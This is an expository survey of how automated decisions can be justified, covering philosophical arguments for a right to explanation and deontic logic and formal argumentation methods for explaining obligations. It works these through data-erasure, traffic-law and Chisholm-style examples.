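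It isn't always possible to ask everyone affected, and some people, such as small children, can't answer. Henselmans and colleagues therefore distinguish a "hard" version of Habermas's programme, which requires actual discussion with the people affected, from a "soft" version, in which someone anticipates their counterarguments. They place a 2026 proposal by Levine and colleagues for aligning AI systems in the soft category. Habermas himself favoured the hard version, but a designer can use both. Henselmans and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Flechtner, which found that simulations with current language models fall short of standards for deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions. On that evidence, simulating the people affected may help a designer prepare to talk with them but shouldn't replace talking with them.

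### Reasons that people can use

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a computer model to evaluate its schoolteachers and used the scores to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and secret, and teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they couldn't explain.

Vredenburgh uses this case to argue for a moral right to explanation. She bases it on people's interest in *informed self-advocacy*, which includes being able to tell decision-makers what one needs, adapt one's behaviour to the rules and get mistakes corrected. This interest is especially strong in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, because someone who has to live under a set of rules has a strong complaint if she can't find out what they are.

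The information people need depends on what they want to do with it. To plan, they need to know the rules and what generally helps a person satisfy them. To contest a decision or help shape a rule, they also need to know the main reasons for it. Vredenburgh gives the example of Kyle Behm, who was rejected for several low-skilled jobs. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have that kind of help and wouldn't know what to do with a score of "red". They would need to know why the employer thought the test measured anything relevant to the job. CK would have needed the same kind of explanation from the firm in Vienna if it had marked her down for her address.

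Vredenburgh also has to show that the right would not cost too much. Detailed explanations tailored to each person would be expensive, and most people couldn't use a technical one. She proposes that institutions give high-level descriptions of their rules and that people have access to free experts. This demands less than public justification, because the institution has to provide the rule and some information about why it is appropriate, but not reasons that every citizen should accept. In the Robodebt case, a description of the averaging rule would have revealed the mistake. But if the council had the wrong date of birth for the heating-grant applicant's daughter, the applicant would need to see the data as well as the rule.

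Lazar thinks the powerful owe explanations primarily to the political community, not only to the person a decision affects. He imagines a town that chooses a thousand litter constables by a secret computer process and keeps no record. The next day they order people to pick up litter, but none of them can prove that the town appointed them. Lazar concludes that the town has not given them any authority. On his view, legitimate power requires publicity, meaning that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether those in power have the right to decide, stay within their limits and follow proper procedures.

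A "mere justification", which only shows that an act was permissible, is not enough. Even if a wise dictator had an excellent justification for every decree, citizens would still have good reason to overthrow him. They need to know which rules and evidence he used, whether he treated like cases alike and who authorised him. Lazar doesn't require institutions to explain every decision, as long as they can do so on request. If publicity would defeat the purpose, as with military systems, they can explain themselves privately to elected representatives. He applies these standards most fully to public bodies and to companies that govern on the public's behalf, for example by enforcing copyright online. The standards may not all apply to ordinary market power, such as a phone operator's choice of customers.

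Other philosophers doubt that such a right exists. *No right to an explanation* rejects most versions of it, including the one based on public reason, while *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* recommends evaluating automated decisions by their outcomes instead. Outcomes can reveal discrimination, but nobody can tell from a list of Robodebt notices which ones were wrong without knowing how the government should have calculated income. That standard also needs a justification.

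### Do machines face a higher standard than people?

In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords said that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues object in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018) that people could not meet this standard. They quote a researcher who says that human credit checkers decide largely in the first few seconds, based on how much they like the applicant. People are often mistaken about their own motives and are good at inventing reasons afterwards.

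Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation but object to demands for too much detail. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday night because she is saving for a house, that reason explains her decision, and a list of her brain states would not improve the explanation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls understanding behaviour through beliefs and desires the "intentional stance". Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of algorithms to be similarly short and selective, because their purpose is to justify an action, not to describe a mechanism.

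People do seem to apply a double standard. In three experiments, Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) found that participants demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society that the researchers think people wrongly believe they understand how others decide. Their comparison with judges needs some care, because a judge may not have to describe her thought processes but usually has to publish legal grounds that a higher court can examine.

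Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are opaque but defends a higher standard for AI systems because their hidden processes may be more dangerous. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar environments, so their hidden processes are fairly uniform, and even their prejudices are predictable. AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data, so they may discriminate in ways nobody has seen before while still producing respectable reasons. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* adds that people can often make sense of a human decision from the social norms behind it, even if the decision-maker offers no reasons.

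Stating a reason can also change what a person does next. According to *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, people who give reasons for their decisions often then regulate their behaviour to fit those reasons, and AI explanation systems lack this feature. If a manager says that she hires on experience, her colleagues can hold her to that in later decisions, even if she had a different motive the first time.

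These replies justify more testing and inspection of AI systems than of people. They don't show that a rejected applicant needs a technical account of the model, so Zerilli and colleagues can still be right about what to tell her. Lazar's reply applies to both people and machines. A public authority can show which procedure it followed, what evidence it used and who was responsible without examining anyone's private motives. He thinks institutions using algorithms can do the same.

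### When people disagree about the norms

Reasonable people also disagree about the norms themselves. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide who gets the last intensive-care bed. Some people would give the bed to the sickest patient and others to the youngest, and neither group need be ignorant or selfish. Weighing severity against age doesn't settle the disagreement if the groups assign different weights, and there may be no principle that everybody accepts.

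Recent proposals for aligning AI seek agreement on principles or norms. According to Henselmans and colleagues, Gabriel and Keeling argued in 2025 that principles based on fair processes and open to public justification should regulate AI systems. Contractualist proposals, including the one by Levine and colleagues, rely on norms that people with different interests and values would endorse, rather than on a sum of preferences. In the hospital, if seven people in ten preferred to save the young, adding up preferences would put older patients last. A contractualist approach would require the hospital to consider whether older patients could reasonably reject such a rule.

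A fair process may not end the disagreement, because people also dispute which processes are fair, which objections are reasonable and whom to consult. But it can still give the losing side a reason to accept the decision as legitimate. Lazar distinguishes whether a decision is right from whether the decision-maker reached it properly and had the authority to make it. A patient's family could believe that the hospital chose the wrong principle and still accept that an accountable body chose it openly, after hearing their objections. The hospital should then claim only that its decision was legitimate, not that it settled the moral question.

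### Does a justification need a general principle?

Moral particularists, most famously Jonathan Dancy, deny that moral reasoning depends on general principles. They argue that a feature can count for an action in one case and against it, or not at all, in another. A promise is normally a reason to keep it, but a promise to help with a burglary may be no reason to help. The Dagstuhl model allows for this, because the polarity of a feature can vary with the person and the issue. Ana could therefore justify missing lunch by describing her relative's need and her promise, without stating a rule about relatives and promises.

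She still commits herself to something general. If her friend misses their next lunch for the same kind of reason, she must either accept his excuse or point to a relevant difference. If she does neither, her description of the first case left out something that mattered to her.

A public institution needs more than this. Lazar requires it to follow clear rules that people can know in advance, and Vredenburgh's argument depends on people being able to plan around such rules. If the council told each applicant only that the reasons in her case weighed against her, nobody could work out whether to apply or check whether the council treated the next applicant the same way.

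Institutions don't have to write all their rules beforehand, though. Ilaria Canavotto, John Horty and Eric Pacuit take the common law as a model for machine ethics, because its judges develop norms gradually, in response to the circumstances of particular cases. They consider, for example, a robot childminder. Parents could hardly list every rule for looking after a child, but they could decide difficult cases as they came up, and each decision would constrain what the robot may do in later ones.

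## How does deontic logic show why an obligation holds?

Wherever a norm comes from, someone who relies on it has to show that it creates a duty in the case at hand. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, makes this step exact. A duty holds if it follows from a list of norms and facts, and the norms and facts it follows from explain why it holds.

Showing why an obligation holds can be hard even when it seems to follow from a rule and a fact. In one of the best-known families of deontic logics, which goes back to the Swedish logician Lennart Åqvist, "if the company has processed data unlawfully, it must erase them" and "the company has processed data unlawfully" don't together imply a duty to erase the data. In *Deontic Explanations in Åqvist's Systems*, Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent (2025) define what an explanation of a duty is, encounter this problem in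 the erasure case and propose a repair.

### Ranking possible worlds

Åqvist's systems interpret norms using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, ranked from better to worse. The formula O(B/A) means that B is obligatory given A. It is true if B holds in all the best A-worlds, which are the worlds where A holds that no other A-world outranks. O(B), without a condition, is true if B holds in all the best worlds overall. The permission P(B/A) is true if B holds in at least one of the best A-worlds.

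The erasure case has the same structure as a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. A man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. Van der Torre (2022), in *Deontic Explanations*, a talk in Toulouse, ranks the four worlds of this puzzle by the norms that the man violates in them. The same ranking works for the company:

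| Rank | Processing | Data | Norms the company violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lawful | kept | none |
| 2 | lawful | erased | the agreement to keep the data |
| 3 | unlawful | erased | the duty to process lawfully |
| 4 | unlawful | kept | the duty to process lawfully and the duty to erase |

All three norms of the example are true in this ranking. In the best world overall, the company processes the data lawfully. In the best world with lawful processing, it keeps the data, and in the best world with unlawful processing, it erases them. Swapping the two middle rows would not change this. A logic that only separates ideal worlds from all the others could not represent the duty to erase in this way, because both worlds with unlawful processing fall short of the ideal and the logic could not rank one above the other.

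Åqvist's three original systems, called E, F and G, differ in what they assume about the ranking. E assumes almost nothing, so worlds can outrank each other in a circle, leaving no best world. F requires at least one best world for every condition that can be true. G adds that any two worlds are comparable and that the ranking is transitive, meaning that if one world is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. Rozplokhas (2024), in *LEGO-like Small Model Constructions for Åqvist's Logics*, notes that assumptions like transitivity are controversial when the ranking stands for moral or legal goodness, which is why the weaker systems remain important.

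### Explanations with nothing superfluous

An explanation connects an *explanandum*, the statement that needs explaining, with an *explanans*, the statements that explain it. (Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent use the two words the other way round.) They start from a knowledge base, a list of norms and facts. A part of the list is a **minimal deontic explanation** of an obligation if it meets two conditions:

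1. The obligation follows from it.
2. No other part of the list both follows from it and is enough to yield the obligation.

A simplified version of Austrian traffic law illustrates this. One rule requires drivers to keep their lights on in bad weather, another requires the same in darkness, and a third requires them to pay a toll on federal highways. A driver might ask why she must have her lights on whenever the weather is bad or it is dark.

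The two rules about lights are enough to answer her. In each of the best worlds where the weather is bad or it is dark, the lights are on. If the weather is bad in such a world, that world is also among the best bad-weather worlds, so the lights are on there. The same reasoning works for darkness. All three rules together also entail the obligation, but they are not a minimal explanation, because the two about lights follow from them and are enough on their own. The toll rule is therefore unnecessary.

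The definition also covers violations. If the weather is bad and the driver's lights are off, the two rules about lights and these two facts minimally explain why she has violated the combined obligation.

Several minimal explanations can exist for the same conclusion. In poor visibility, Austrian drivers must use low-beam headlights, front fog lights or both. A driver may therefore use headlights because she may use them alone, and also because she may use them with fog lights. The **complete deontic explanation** joins all the minimal explanations with "or". The formalization of this example had to list each permitted combination as a separate norm, because in Åqvist's systems the permission to choose does not follow from the obligation, although "use headlights or fog lights" suggests it in ordinary language.

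A customer who wants to contest a decision has good reason to ask for the complete explanation. If a minimal explanation of a duty relies on a false claim, she may refute that claim and then find that the duty still follows from other facts.

### The missing duty to erase

The knowledge base for the erasure case contains three norms: O(lawful), O(erase/unlawful) and O(keep/lawful). The obligation to be explained is O(erase), and the explanation still needs the fact that the company processed the data unlawfully.

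Suppose the logician adds the fact that the processing was unlawful. This places the actual world in one of the two bottom rows of the table, but it doesn't change the ranking. O(erase) depends on the best world overall, which is still the one in the top row, where the company keeps the data. So O(erase) is false, even though O(erase/unlawful) is true and the processing was unlawful. Logicians call the step from a conditional obligation and a true condition to an unconditional obligation *factual detachment*, and it fails in Åqvist's systems.

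The logician might reply that the processing is over and nobody can undo it. In Åqvist's systems, a fact is *settled* if it holds in every world under consideration. When the condition of a conditional obligation is settled, the obligation does follow, by a step called *strong factual detachment*. If the unlawful processing is settled, it occurs in every world under consideration. The company erases the data in the best of these worlds, so O(erase) follows.

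Unfortunately, O(keep) follows too, because Åqvist's systems also allow *deontic detachment*, where the condition need not be true as long as it is obligatory. The company ought to process the data lawfully, and if it processes them lawfully it ought to keep them, so it ought to keep them. The customer would learn that the company must both erase her data and keep them.

O(lawful) requires lawful processing in all the best worlds, but once it is settled that the processing was unlawful, no worlds with lawful processing remain. In F and G this is a contradiction, from which everything follows. E avoids the contradiction because it allows rankings with no best world. But if there are no best worlds, anything is trivially true in "all the best worlds", so every unconditional obligation follows, including one to paint the office green. The program could then explain the duty to erase by citing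 only the duty to process lawfully and the settled fact that the company didn't, without using the rule about erasing unlawfully processed data.

Some logicians still think that strong factual detachment is right for cases like this. They hold that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible, so once unlawful processing is settled, the duty to process lawfully no longer applies and should be removed from the list. Ciabattoni and colleagues leave this option for future work because it needs a method for updating the knowledge base as facts come in. Removing the duty would also disadvantage a customer who wants to complain about the processing, since the norm she relies on would no longer be listed.

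### An obligation tied to its trigger

The repair starts from the logician David Makinson's remark that unconditional obligation is "deceptively ambiguous". "The company must erase the data" can mean that erasing is obligatory given no information about the world, given complete information, or given what is currently known. Åqvist's O(erase) has the first meaning. In that sense, the company should keep the data, because a company that had done everything right would be keeping them. But the customer is asking what the company must do given what has happened.

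Ciabattoni and colleagues therefore add an obligation with an index that records the fact behind it. In the erasure case, "erasing is obligatory because of the unlawful processing" is true if five conditions hold:

1. Given unlawful processing, erasing is obligatory.
2. The company did process the data unlawfully.
3. It is possible that the company has processed the data unlawfully and erases them, so it can comply.
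4. It is possible that the company has processed the data unlawfully and keeps them, so it can also fail to comply.
5. It is possible that the company processes the data lawfully, so the unlawful processing was avoidable in principle.

The first two conditions amount to factual detachment. The fourth, that failing to comply must be possible, is needed because O(unlawful/unlawful) is true in Åqvist's systems, since all the best worlds with unlawful processing contain unlawful processing. Without this condition, the company's unlawful processing would make unlawful processing obligatory. The fifth condition distinguishes the new obligation from norms such as O(lawful), which are unconditional and so have nothing to detach.

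Adding the relevant possibilities to the knowledge base produces the correct explanation. The company must erase the data because the law requires this after unlawful processing, the company processed the data unlawfully although lawful processing was possible, and it is now able to either erase or keep them. O(keep) also remains true, and the duty to process lawfully and the agreement together explain it. The two obligations don't contradict each other because they are different kinds of "ought".

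The returned explanation is slightly longer than necessary in F and G because it includes the possibility of complying. These two systems guarantee a best world with unlawful processing, and the company erases the data in that world, so the norm and the fact already imply that complying is possible. By definition, a minimal explanation should include this premise only in E.

### Deciding what to do now

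A customer could still be puzzled to see O(keep) on the list of true obligations. The philosopher Richmond Thomason distinguished between *judging* what someone has done and *deliberating* about what to do next. In deliberation, people take the facts as they are and set aside whether those facts are anyone's fault. Ciabattoni and colleagues define a **deliberative obligation** for this purpose. An action is deliberatively obligatory in a given context if:

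- the context doesn't already determine whether the action takes place;
- the context yields an obligation to do it, either without a condition or tied to a fact;
- no more specific fact in the context yields a permission to do the opposite.

Before anybody knows how the company processed the data, the company has two deliberative obligations, to process the data lawfully and to keep them. Once the unlawful processing is recorded, its only deliberative obligation is to erase them. The obligation to process lawfully drops out because the context now rules out lawful processing. The obligation to keep the data drops out because the duty to erase implies a permission to erase, which depends on a specific fact. O(lawful) remains in the knowledge base, so a customer who wants a judgement rather than a plan can still derive the violation.

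A norm that overrides a more general one can itself be overridden by a still more specific norm, and so on. Suppose a company must erase unlawfully processed data, must keep such data if a tax retention rule applies, and must erase it once the retention period has ended. If all these conditions hold, the company must erase the data, because the last norm is the most specific. It overrides the retention exception and leaves the original duty to erase unchanged.

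Permissions work in a similar way. Austrian law, in simplified form, forbids vehicles longer than 12 metres to drive, but permits them if aerodynamic devices put them over the limit by no more than 500 millimetres. If a lorry meets that condition, this fact and the exception together explain why it may drive. For a lorry shorter than 12 metres, the two rules yield no permission, because Ciabattoni and colleagues require a norm that supports the permission, not just the absence of a prohibition. Someone has to add a rule that shorter vehicles may drive.

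A ranking can also show whether a case is an exception or a violation. Van der Torre's example is a holiday village that forbids fences, requires any fence to be white, and allows fences at cottages by the sea. Away from the sea, a cottage with a white fence ranks below one without a fence, so the fence is a violation and the owner can be fined even though it is the right colour. By the sea the two rank equally, so a white fence is a permitted exception.

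The choice of system can affect the answer. For example, a driver in poor visibility may have broken low-beam headlights. The general rule allows fog lights without headlights, so in G the duty to use one or the other still applies to her, and she must switch on her fog lights. If she is in a tunnel, where a special rule allows only headlights, she must also leave her fog lights off. G shows this conflict, but F doesn't, because in F the general duty no longer follows once the headlights are off.

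### Facts that make the difference

The customer had asked why the company must erase her data *rather than* keep them. To answer such questions, Ciabattoni and colleagues look for two facts. The first is true and triggers the actual obligation. The second would support the alternative, but it either doesn't follow from what is known or is less specific than the first. The two actions must also be incompatible.

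In the erasure case, the pair is unlawful rather than lawful processing, which is the point the customer would have to dispute. For a lorry that is too long, the contrast is between exceeding 12 metres and exceeding it by a small margin because of an aerodynamic device, so its owner learns what would make the lorry legal. (Van Berkel and Straßer derive contrastive explanations from a dialogue instead.)

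Sometimes the decisive fact isn't in any of the norms. Germany introduced a charge for using its highways and gave owners of vehicles registered in Germany a tax benefit of the same amount. Austria sued, and in June 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union found indirect discrimination. To reconstruct the reasoning, Ciabattoni and colleagues add statements about what is normally the case: most people with a car registered in Germany are German, and most people without one are not. They then rank worlds both by how normal they are and by how good they are, and compare only the most normal worlds where someone pays and the most normal worlds where she doesn't.

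As a result, German users may normally avoid paying, and other users must normally pay. Whether a user is German explains this difference, although the norms mention only where the car is registered. This explanation applies to typical cases. A German who lives in Vienna and registers her car there would have to pay, and someone advising her would need the rule about registration.

### What people can learn from a proof or a counter-model

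The definitions above specify what counts as an explanation, but a program also needs a method for finding one. Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent (2024) developed one for system E in *Dyadic Obligations*. It starts from the statement to be proved and breaks it down step by step into simpler ones. The method is *analytic*, meaning that a proof contains only pieces of the statement it proves, apart from some negations and a technical marker for the best worlds, so a person checking the proof will never come across a premise from elsewhere.

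If the search finds a proof, the proof shows which norms and facts the obligation depends on. If it fails, the program can extract a *counter-model* from a single failed attempt. A counter-model is a ranking of worlds in which all the premises are true and the supposed obligation is false. It shows why something is *not* obligatory, which a list of norms cannot do by itself.

Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent demonstrate this on a puzzle called the gentle murder. It has four statements: you ought not to kill; if you kill, you ought to kill gently; killing gently is killing; and you do kill. In many deontic logics, the last three statements imply that you ought to kill. In the logic E, the search for a proof of this fails and produces just two worlds, one with a gentle killing and one without any killing, and ranks neither above the other. Both are therefore among the best worlds, and since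 nobody kills in one of them, killing is not obligatory. Another search shows that all four statements are consistent by ranking the world without killing above the one with a gentle killing.

A counter-model could also help the customer in the erasure case, who might claim that the agreement obliges the company to keep her data even after unlawful processing. The ranking in the table shows that her claim doesn't follow from the three norms, because all three are true in it and yet the company erases the data in the best world with unlawful processing. However, her contract might contain another clause that nobody has entered, and adding it could rule out this counter-model.

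Counter-models never need to be very large. Rozplokhas shows how to build small ones for E, F, G and a fourth system in the same family, and how to translate the search for them into a problem that standard software, called a SAT solver, can handle. It is unclear whether customers would understand a ranking of worlds. Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent think that drawing the worlds in layers makes the ideas easier to explain to people without training, but they support their framework with legal examples rather than tests on readers.

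The formulas also don't specify who has an obligation. O(erase/unlawful), for example, means only that erasing is obligatory. In *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, Lyon and van Berkel (2024) work with a different family of logics, in which obligations belong to particular agents and concern what those agents can bring about. Their program also returns a proof or a counter-model, which they call a certificate. They use the program to check what duties an agent has, whether a planned action complies with them, and whether the agent can still fulfil all of them together.

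In one example, Yara has promised to return a friend's hammer before noon, and walking to his house would get her there in time. She has a duty to arrive before noon, but a counter-model in which she drives and arrives on time is enough to show that she has no duty to walk.

### Where the norms come from, and which one wins

A proof in any of these logics is an internal justification in Alexy's sense, so it takes the norms as given. If the customer asks why unlawful processing should lead to erasure at all, the proof contains no answer. Van der Torre gives the example of a park that bans bicycles because bicycles count as vehicles and vehicles may not enter. If a cyclist asks for a further reason, the answer is that the ban promotes road safety. Åqvist's systems do not include such purposes unless someone adds them.

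The framework also has no priorities between norms beyond preferring the more specific one, which does not resolve every conflict. Suppose the tax law requires companies to keep all sales records, and some of the customer's sales records were processed unlawfully. Some sales records were processed lawfully, and some unlawfully processed data are not sales records, so neither norm is more specific. By the definition of deliberative obligation, the company must then both erase and keep those records. The earlier version of the tax exception avoided this conflict only because it explicitly mentioned unlawful processing.

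Drafters can sometimes write exceptions in that form. But when a constitution conflicts with a statute, or a newer law with an older one, lawyers usually rely on the rank or date of the norms, and the framework cannot represent either.

*Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) addresses the same gap differently, with a system that combines a language model and a deontic logic to check explanations. In this case, the explanation is of why a patient should receive a treatment despite a reason against it. The logic could represent both reasons as conditional norms, but its designers had not built it to let one reason defeat another. The language model rephrased the explanation so that a further fact gave the reason for treatment precedence. The system turned this into a new norm that makes the treatment obligatory given that fact, and the proof then succeeded. The rewriting is convenient,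 but it makes the fact's effect just another premise of the proof, and a patient's family would want to know who decided that the fact has this effect.

Most of the system is monotonic, so new information never removes a conclusion. Even if the tax exception is added to the list, the indexed obligation to erase still follows from the unlawful processing. New facts can remove a conclusion only under the deliberative and contrastive definitions and in the extension with normal cases. Even then, the explanation of a deliberative obligation lists only the norm and the facts that support it. It doesn't record that the program checked for an exception and found none. Other logicians have proposed *stable* explanations, which hold whatever facts are added later, but Ciabattoni and colleagues explain duties from a fixed list.

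Newer logics build in exceptions or detachment. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) lets each obligation and permission carry its own constraints, and allows the facts that trigger them to hold by default. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, state each conditional norm explicitly and detach a duty whenever its condition is true. The duty to erase the data follows directly from the unlawful processing. The agreement creates no duty to keep the data, because the condition for that duty is false.

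Their logic also allows an action to be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction. The agent chooses the decision that violates the smallest total weight of norms. If the tax law weighs more than the duty to erase, the company keeps the sales records, but someone still has to justify the weights. In the simplest version, the duty to erase still applies and the company violates it, whereas a company that relies on a lawful exception has violated nothing.

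## How does formal argumentation justify an obligation against objections?

In formal argumentation, a duty is justified if someone can give an argument for it and answer every argument against it. The theory defines exactly what counts as an answer. An explanation in Åqvist's systems, by contrast, lists the norms and facts that produce a duty but doesn't answer objections, even when the person who asked for the explanation has an objection.

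### Attack and defence

Formal argumentation builds on the *argumentation framework*, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. A framework is a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. An attack is an objection that rules out its target unless someone answers it. At this level, only the pattern of attacks matters, not the content of the arguments.

Suppose a company has unlawfully processed a customer's invoice, and the customer argues that the company must erase it. The company objects that a tax law requires it to keep invoices. The customer replies that the retention period has ended. No argument attacks her reply, so the company's objection fails and her original argument stands again. Her reply *defends* that argument. In general, a set of arguments defends an argument if the set attacks all of that argument's attackers.

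A set is *admissible* if none of its members attack each other and it defends them all. Three stricter kinds of set matter here:

- The **grounded** set starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds every argument they defend, then every argument the enlarged set defends, and so on until there is nothing left to add.
- A **preferred** set is an admissible set that nobody can enlarge without making it inadmissible.
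- A **stable** set contains no internal attacks and attacks every argument outside it.

In the invoice example, all three definitions pick out the customer's two arguments. But suppose the company insists that the retention period runs until December, so that its objection and her reply attack each other. Every argument then has an attacker, so the grounded set is empty. There are two preferred sets, both also stable. One contains the customer's two arguments, and the other contains the company's objection.

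Preferred and stable sets can also differ. If three witnesses in a circle each say that the next one is lying, nobody can defend any of the statements without relying on the witness being accused. The only preferred set is therefore empty, and there is no stable set, since an empty set attacks nothing.

### The arguments for erasing and for keeping

Dung's frameworks take the arguments as given, but *Towards Deontic Explanations Through Dialogue* (van Berkel and Straßer, 2024) constructs them from norms, using a set of rules called the Deontic Argumentation Calculus. The calculus builds on Input/Output logic, in which facts trigger norms, which yield obligations. A norm is a pair such as (unlawful, erase), which means that erasing is obligatory if the processing is unlawful. Labels mark every other statement as a fact, an obligation, or a constraint that the obligations must be consistent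 with.

Some arguments in the calculus give reasons for an obligation:

unlawful (fact), (unlawful, erase) ⇒ erase (obligation)

Some arguments give reasons why a norm is inapplicable in the circumstances. Such an argument defeats every argument that relies on that norm, and this is the only form of attack in the calculus.

Van Berkel and Straßer use Chisholm's puzzle about the neighbours, which has the same structure as the erasure case. Three norms apply to the company: the lawfulness rule (process data lawfully), the agreement (keep lawfully processed data) and the erasure rule (erase unlawfully processed data). The given fact is that the processing was unlawful. The customer wants to know what the company must do now, so a further constraint requires the company's obligations to be consistent with this fact.

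The three norms can't all apply. The lawfulness rule makes lawful processing obligatory, and the calculus allows deontic detachment, so the agreement then makes keeping the data obligatory. The erasure rule makes erasing them obligatory. If any two of the norms apply, the third one can't, which yields arguments E, F and G in this table:

| Argument | Reasons | Conclusion | Defeats |
|---|---|---|---|
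| A | unlawful processing, erasure rule | the company must erase the data | – |
| B | the constraint | the lawfulness rule is inapplicable | C, D, E, F |
| C | lawfulness rule | the company must process the data lawfully | – |
| D | lawfulness rule, agreement | the company must keep the data | – |
| E | unlawful processing, lawfulness rule, agreement | the erasure rule is inapplicable | A, F, G |
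| F | unlawful processing, lawfulness rule, erasure rule | the agreement is inapplicable | D, E, G |
| G | unlawful processing, agreement, erasure rule | the lawfulness rule is inapplicable | C, D, E, F |

The unlawful processing also supports an argument that the three norms cannot all apply together. This argument relies on no norm, so nothing can defeat it.

The same is true of B, so the grounded set starts with these two arguments. B defeats C, D, E and F. Only E defeats A, and only E and F defeat G, so B defends both A and G. The accepted set, which is also the only stable set, consists of A, B, G and the argument about joint inapplicability. A is the argument that the company must erase the data.

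B implies that the company can no longer process the data lawfully, so nobody can use the lawfulness rule to decide what the company should do next. The customer's case for keeping the data depended on that rule, because the agreement by itself covers only data that the company processed lawfully.

But B also defeats C, so the duty to process lawfully isn't an accepted conclusion. "Inapplicable" is an unfortunate word here, since the company broke that rule and is still answerable for it.

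### What counts as settled?

The verdict depends heavily on the constraint. In the earlier paper *Reasoning With and About Norms in Logical Argumentation*, van Berkel and Straßer (2022) show that without the constraint, Chisholm's norms can be applied consistently only in pairs, and that each of the three pairs is consistent. In the erasure case, two of these pairs would oblige the company to erase the data and the third would oblige it to keep them, so the grounded set would contain no duty to erase.

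Somebody therefore has to decide which facts to treat as fixed. Beirlaen and Straßer (2018), in *A structured argumentation framework for detaching conditional obligations*, use a similar example. A house should have no dog; if there is no dog, there should be no warning sign; if there is a dog, there should be a sign. Once it is settled that there is a dog, that fact attacks the duty to have none, and the duty to put up a sign survives. They cite three ways a violation can become settled. Time may have run out, as when a library book is overdue. The act may be irreversible, such as a killing. Or changing the situation may be impossible in practice, for example because the dog's owner refuses to remove it and nobody dares confront her.

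The problem with the stubborn owner could also arise in the erasure case. The company's past processing is settled because it can't be changed. But if the company refuses to erase the data and its program records that refusal as a constraint, the calculus produces an undefeatable argument that the erasure rule is inapplicable, and the company escapes its duty simply by refusing to comply. A justification of this kind should specify which facts are treated as settled, so that the customer can object to any that the company could still change.

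### "Why this duty, despite that one?"

Van Berkel and Straßer turn the framework into a dialogue between an explainer and a questioner. In the erasure case, the program first claims that the company must erase the data. The customer asks why the company must do so despite its duty to keep the data. The program gives argument A: the company processed her data unlawfully, and the law requires it to erase such data. It then asks her which duty to keep the data she means.

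She answers in D that the company must process her data lawfully and that the agreement requires it to keep lawfully processed data. She adds that the two positions are incompatible, because a company that followed all three norms would have to both erase and keep the data. She can also use this conflict against the program's argument, as in E. If the lawfulness rule and the agreement require the company to keep the data, the erasure rule can't apply.

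The program answers both D and E with argument B. The processing was unlawful and can't be undone, so the duty to process lawfully can't guide what the company does now. The customer can't answer B because it doesn't rely on any norm that she could show to be inapplicable.

The dialogue succeeds because it meets four conditions:

1. The explainer gives an argument for the claimed duty and meets every objection to it.
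2. The questioner gives an argument for the rival duty that is incompatible with the explainer's argument.
3. The explainer defeats the rival argument and meets every objection to that defeat.
4. The explainer's defence of the claim is compatible with its case against the rival.

The fourth condition rules out the common fault of defending an obligation with reasons that conflict with each other. Suppose a program concludes that a company must erase a paper file because the company obtained it unlawfully. Someone objects that the company has a duty to keep the file, and the program responds that the company can't keep it because it must give the file to the national archive. Each answer might be defensible, but the company can't both destroy the file and hand it over, and a questioner who points this out shows that the explanation has failed.

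Van Berkel and Straßer place the burden of proof on the explainer for the first and third conditions. The questioner, here the customer, has the burden of showing that the two duties clash and that the explainer has contradicted itself. If the customer had asked why the company must erase her data despite its duty to answer her letters, she couldn't have shown a clash. Van Berkel and Straßer call such a dialogue *semi-successful*, provided that the explainer has defended its claim. If the program had begun by claiming that the company must keep the data, it would have failed, because the customer could have defeated its argument with B and defended the duty to erase.

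### Defensible duties and undisputed ones

Logicians had already connected Input/Output logic with argumentation frameworks, but only through stable sets. A stable set contains or attacks every argument in the framework, including those irrelevant to a customer's question, so an explanation based on one can include more than the customer wants to hear. Van Berkel and Straßer prove that the stable and preferred sets are the same in their calculus. They also prove that the grounded set contains exactly the arguments shared by all stable sets, and that it can always be constructed in at most two rounds. Existing dialogue methods for preferred and grounded sets can therefore explain duties in Input/Output logic.

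If both parties have made every available move and the explainer has made the last move on each point, its argument belongs to a set of the relevant kind. Conversely, an explainer can successfully defend any argument in such a set. The result about two rounds also shortens conversations. The program could have answered E with G and brought in B only after the customer objected with F, but the proof guarantees that in a grounded dialogue it can go straight to B.

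The choice between preferred and grounded sets matters when norms really conflict. For example, the erasure rule requires the company to erase the unlawfully processed sales records, but a tax rule requires it to keep them. Suppose nobody has ranked the two rules. The program claims that the company must erase the records. The customer objects that the tax rule applies, so the erasure rule can't. The program replies that the erasure rule applies, so the tax rule can't.

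In a dialogue about preferred sets, the questioner may not repeat an argument in the same line of exchange, so the customer runs out of objections and the program succeeds. A program that claimed the contrary duty would also succeed. In a dialogue about the grounded set, the explainer may not repeat an argument, so when the customer makes her objection again, the program fails, whichever duty it claimed. A company could truthfully call its duty "justified" in the preferred sense and leave out that the contrary duty is equally justified. If it intends to tell people that it *must* do something, it should use the grounded standard or admit that the law, as entered in its program, supports both answers.

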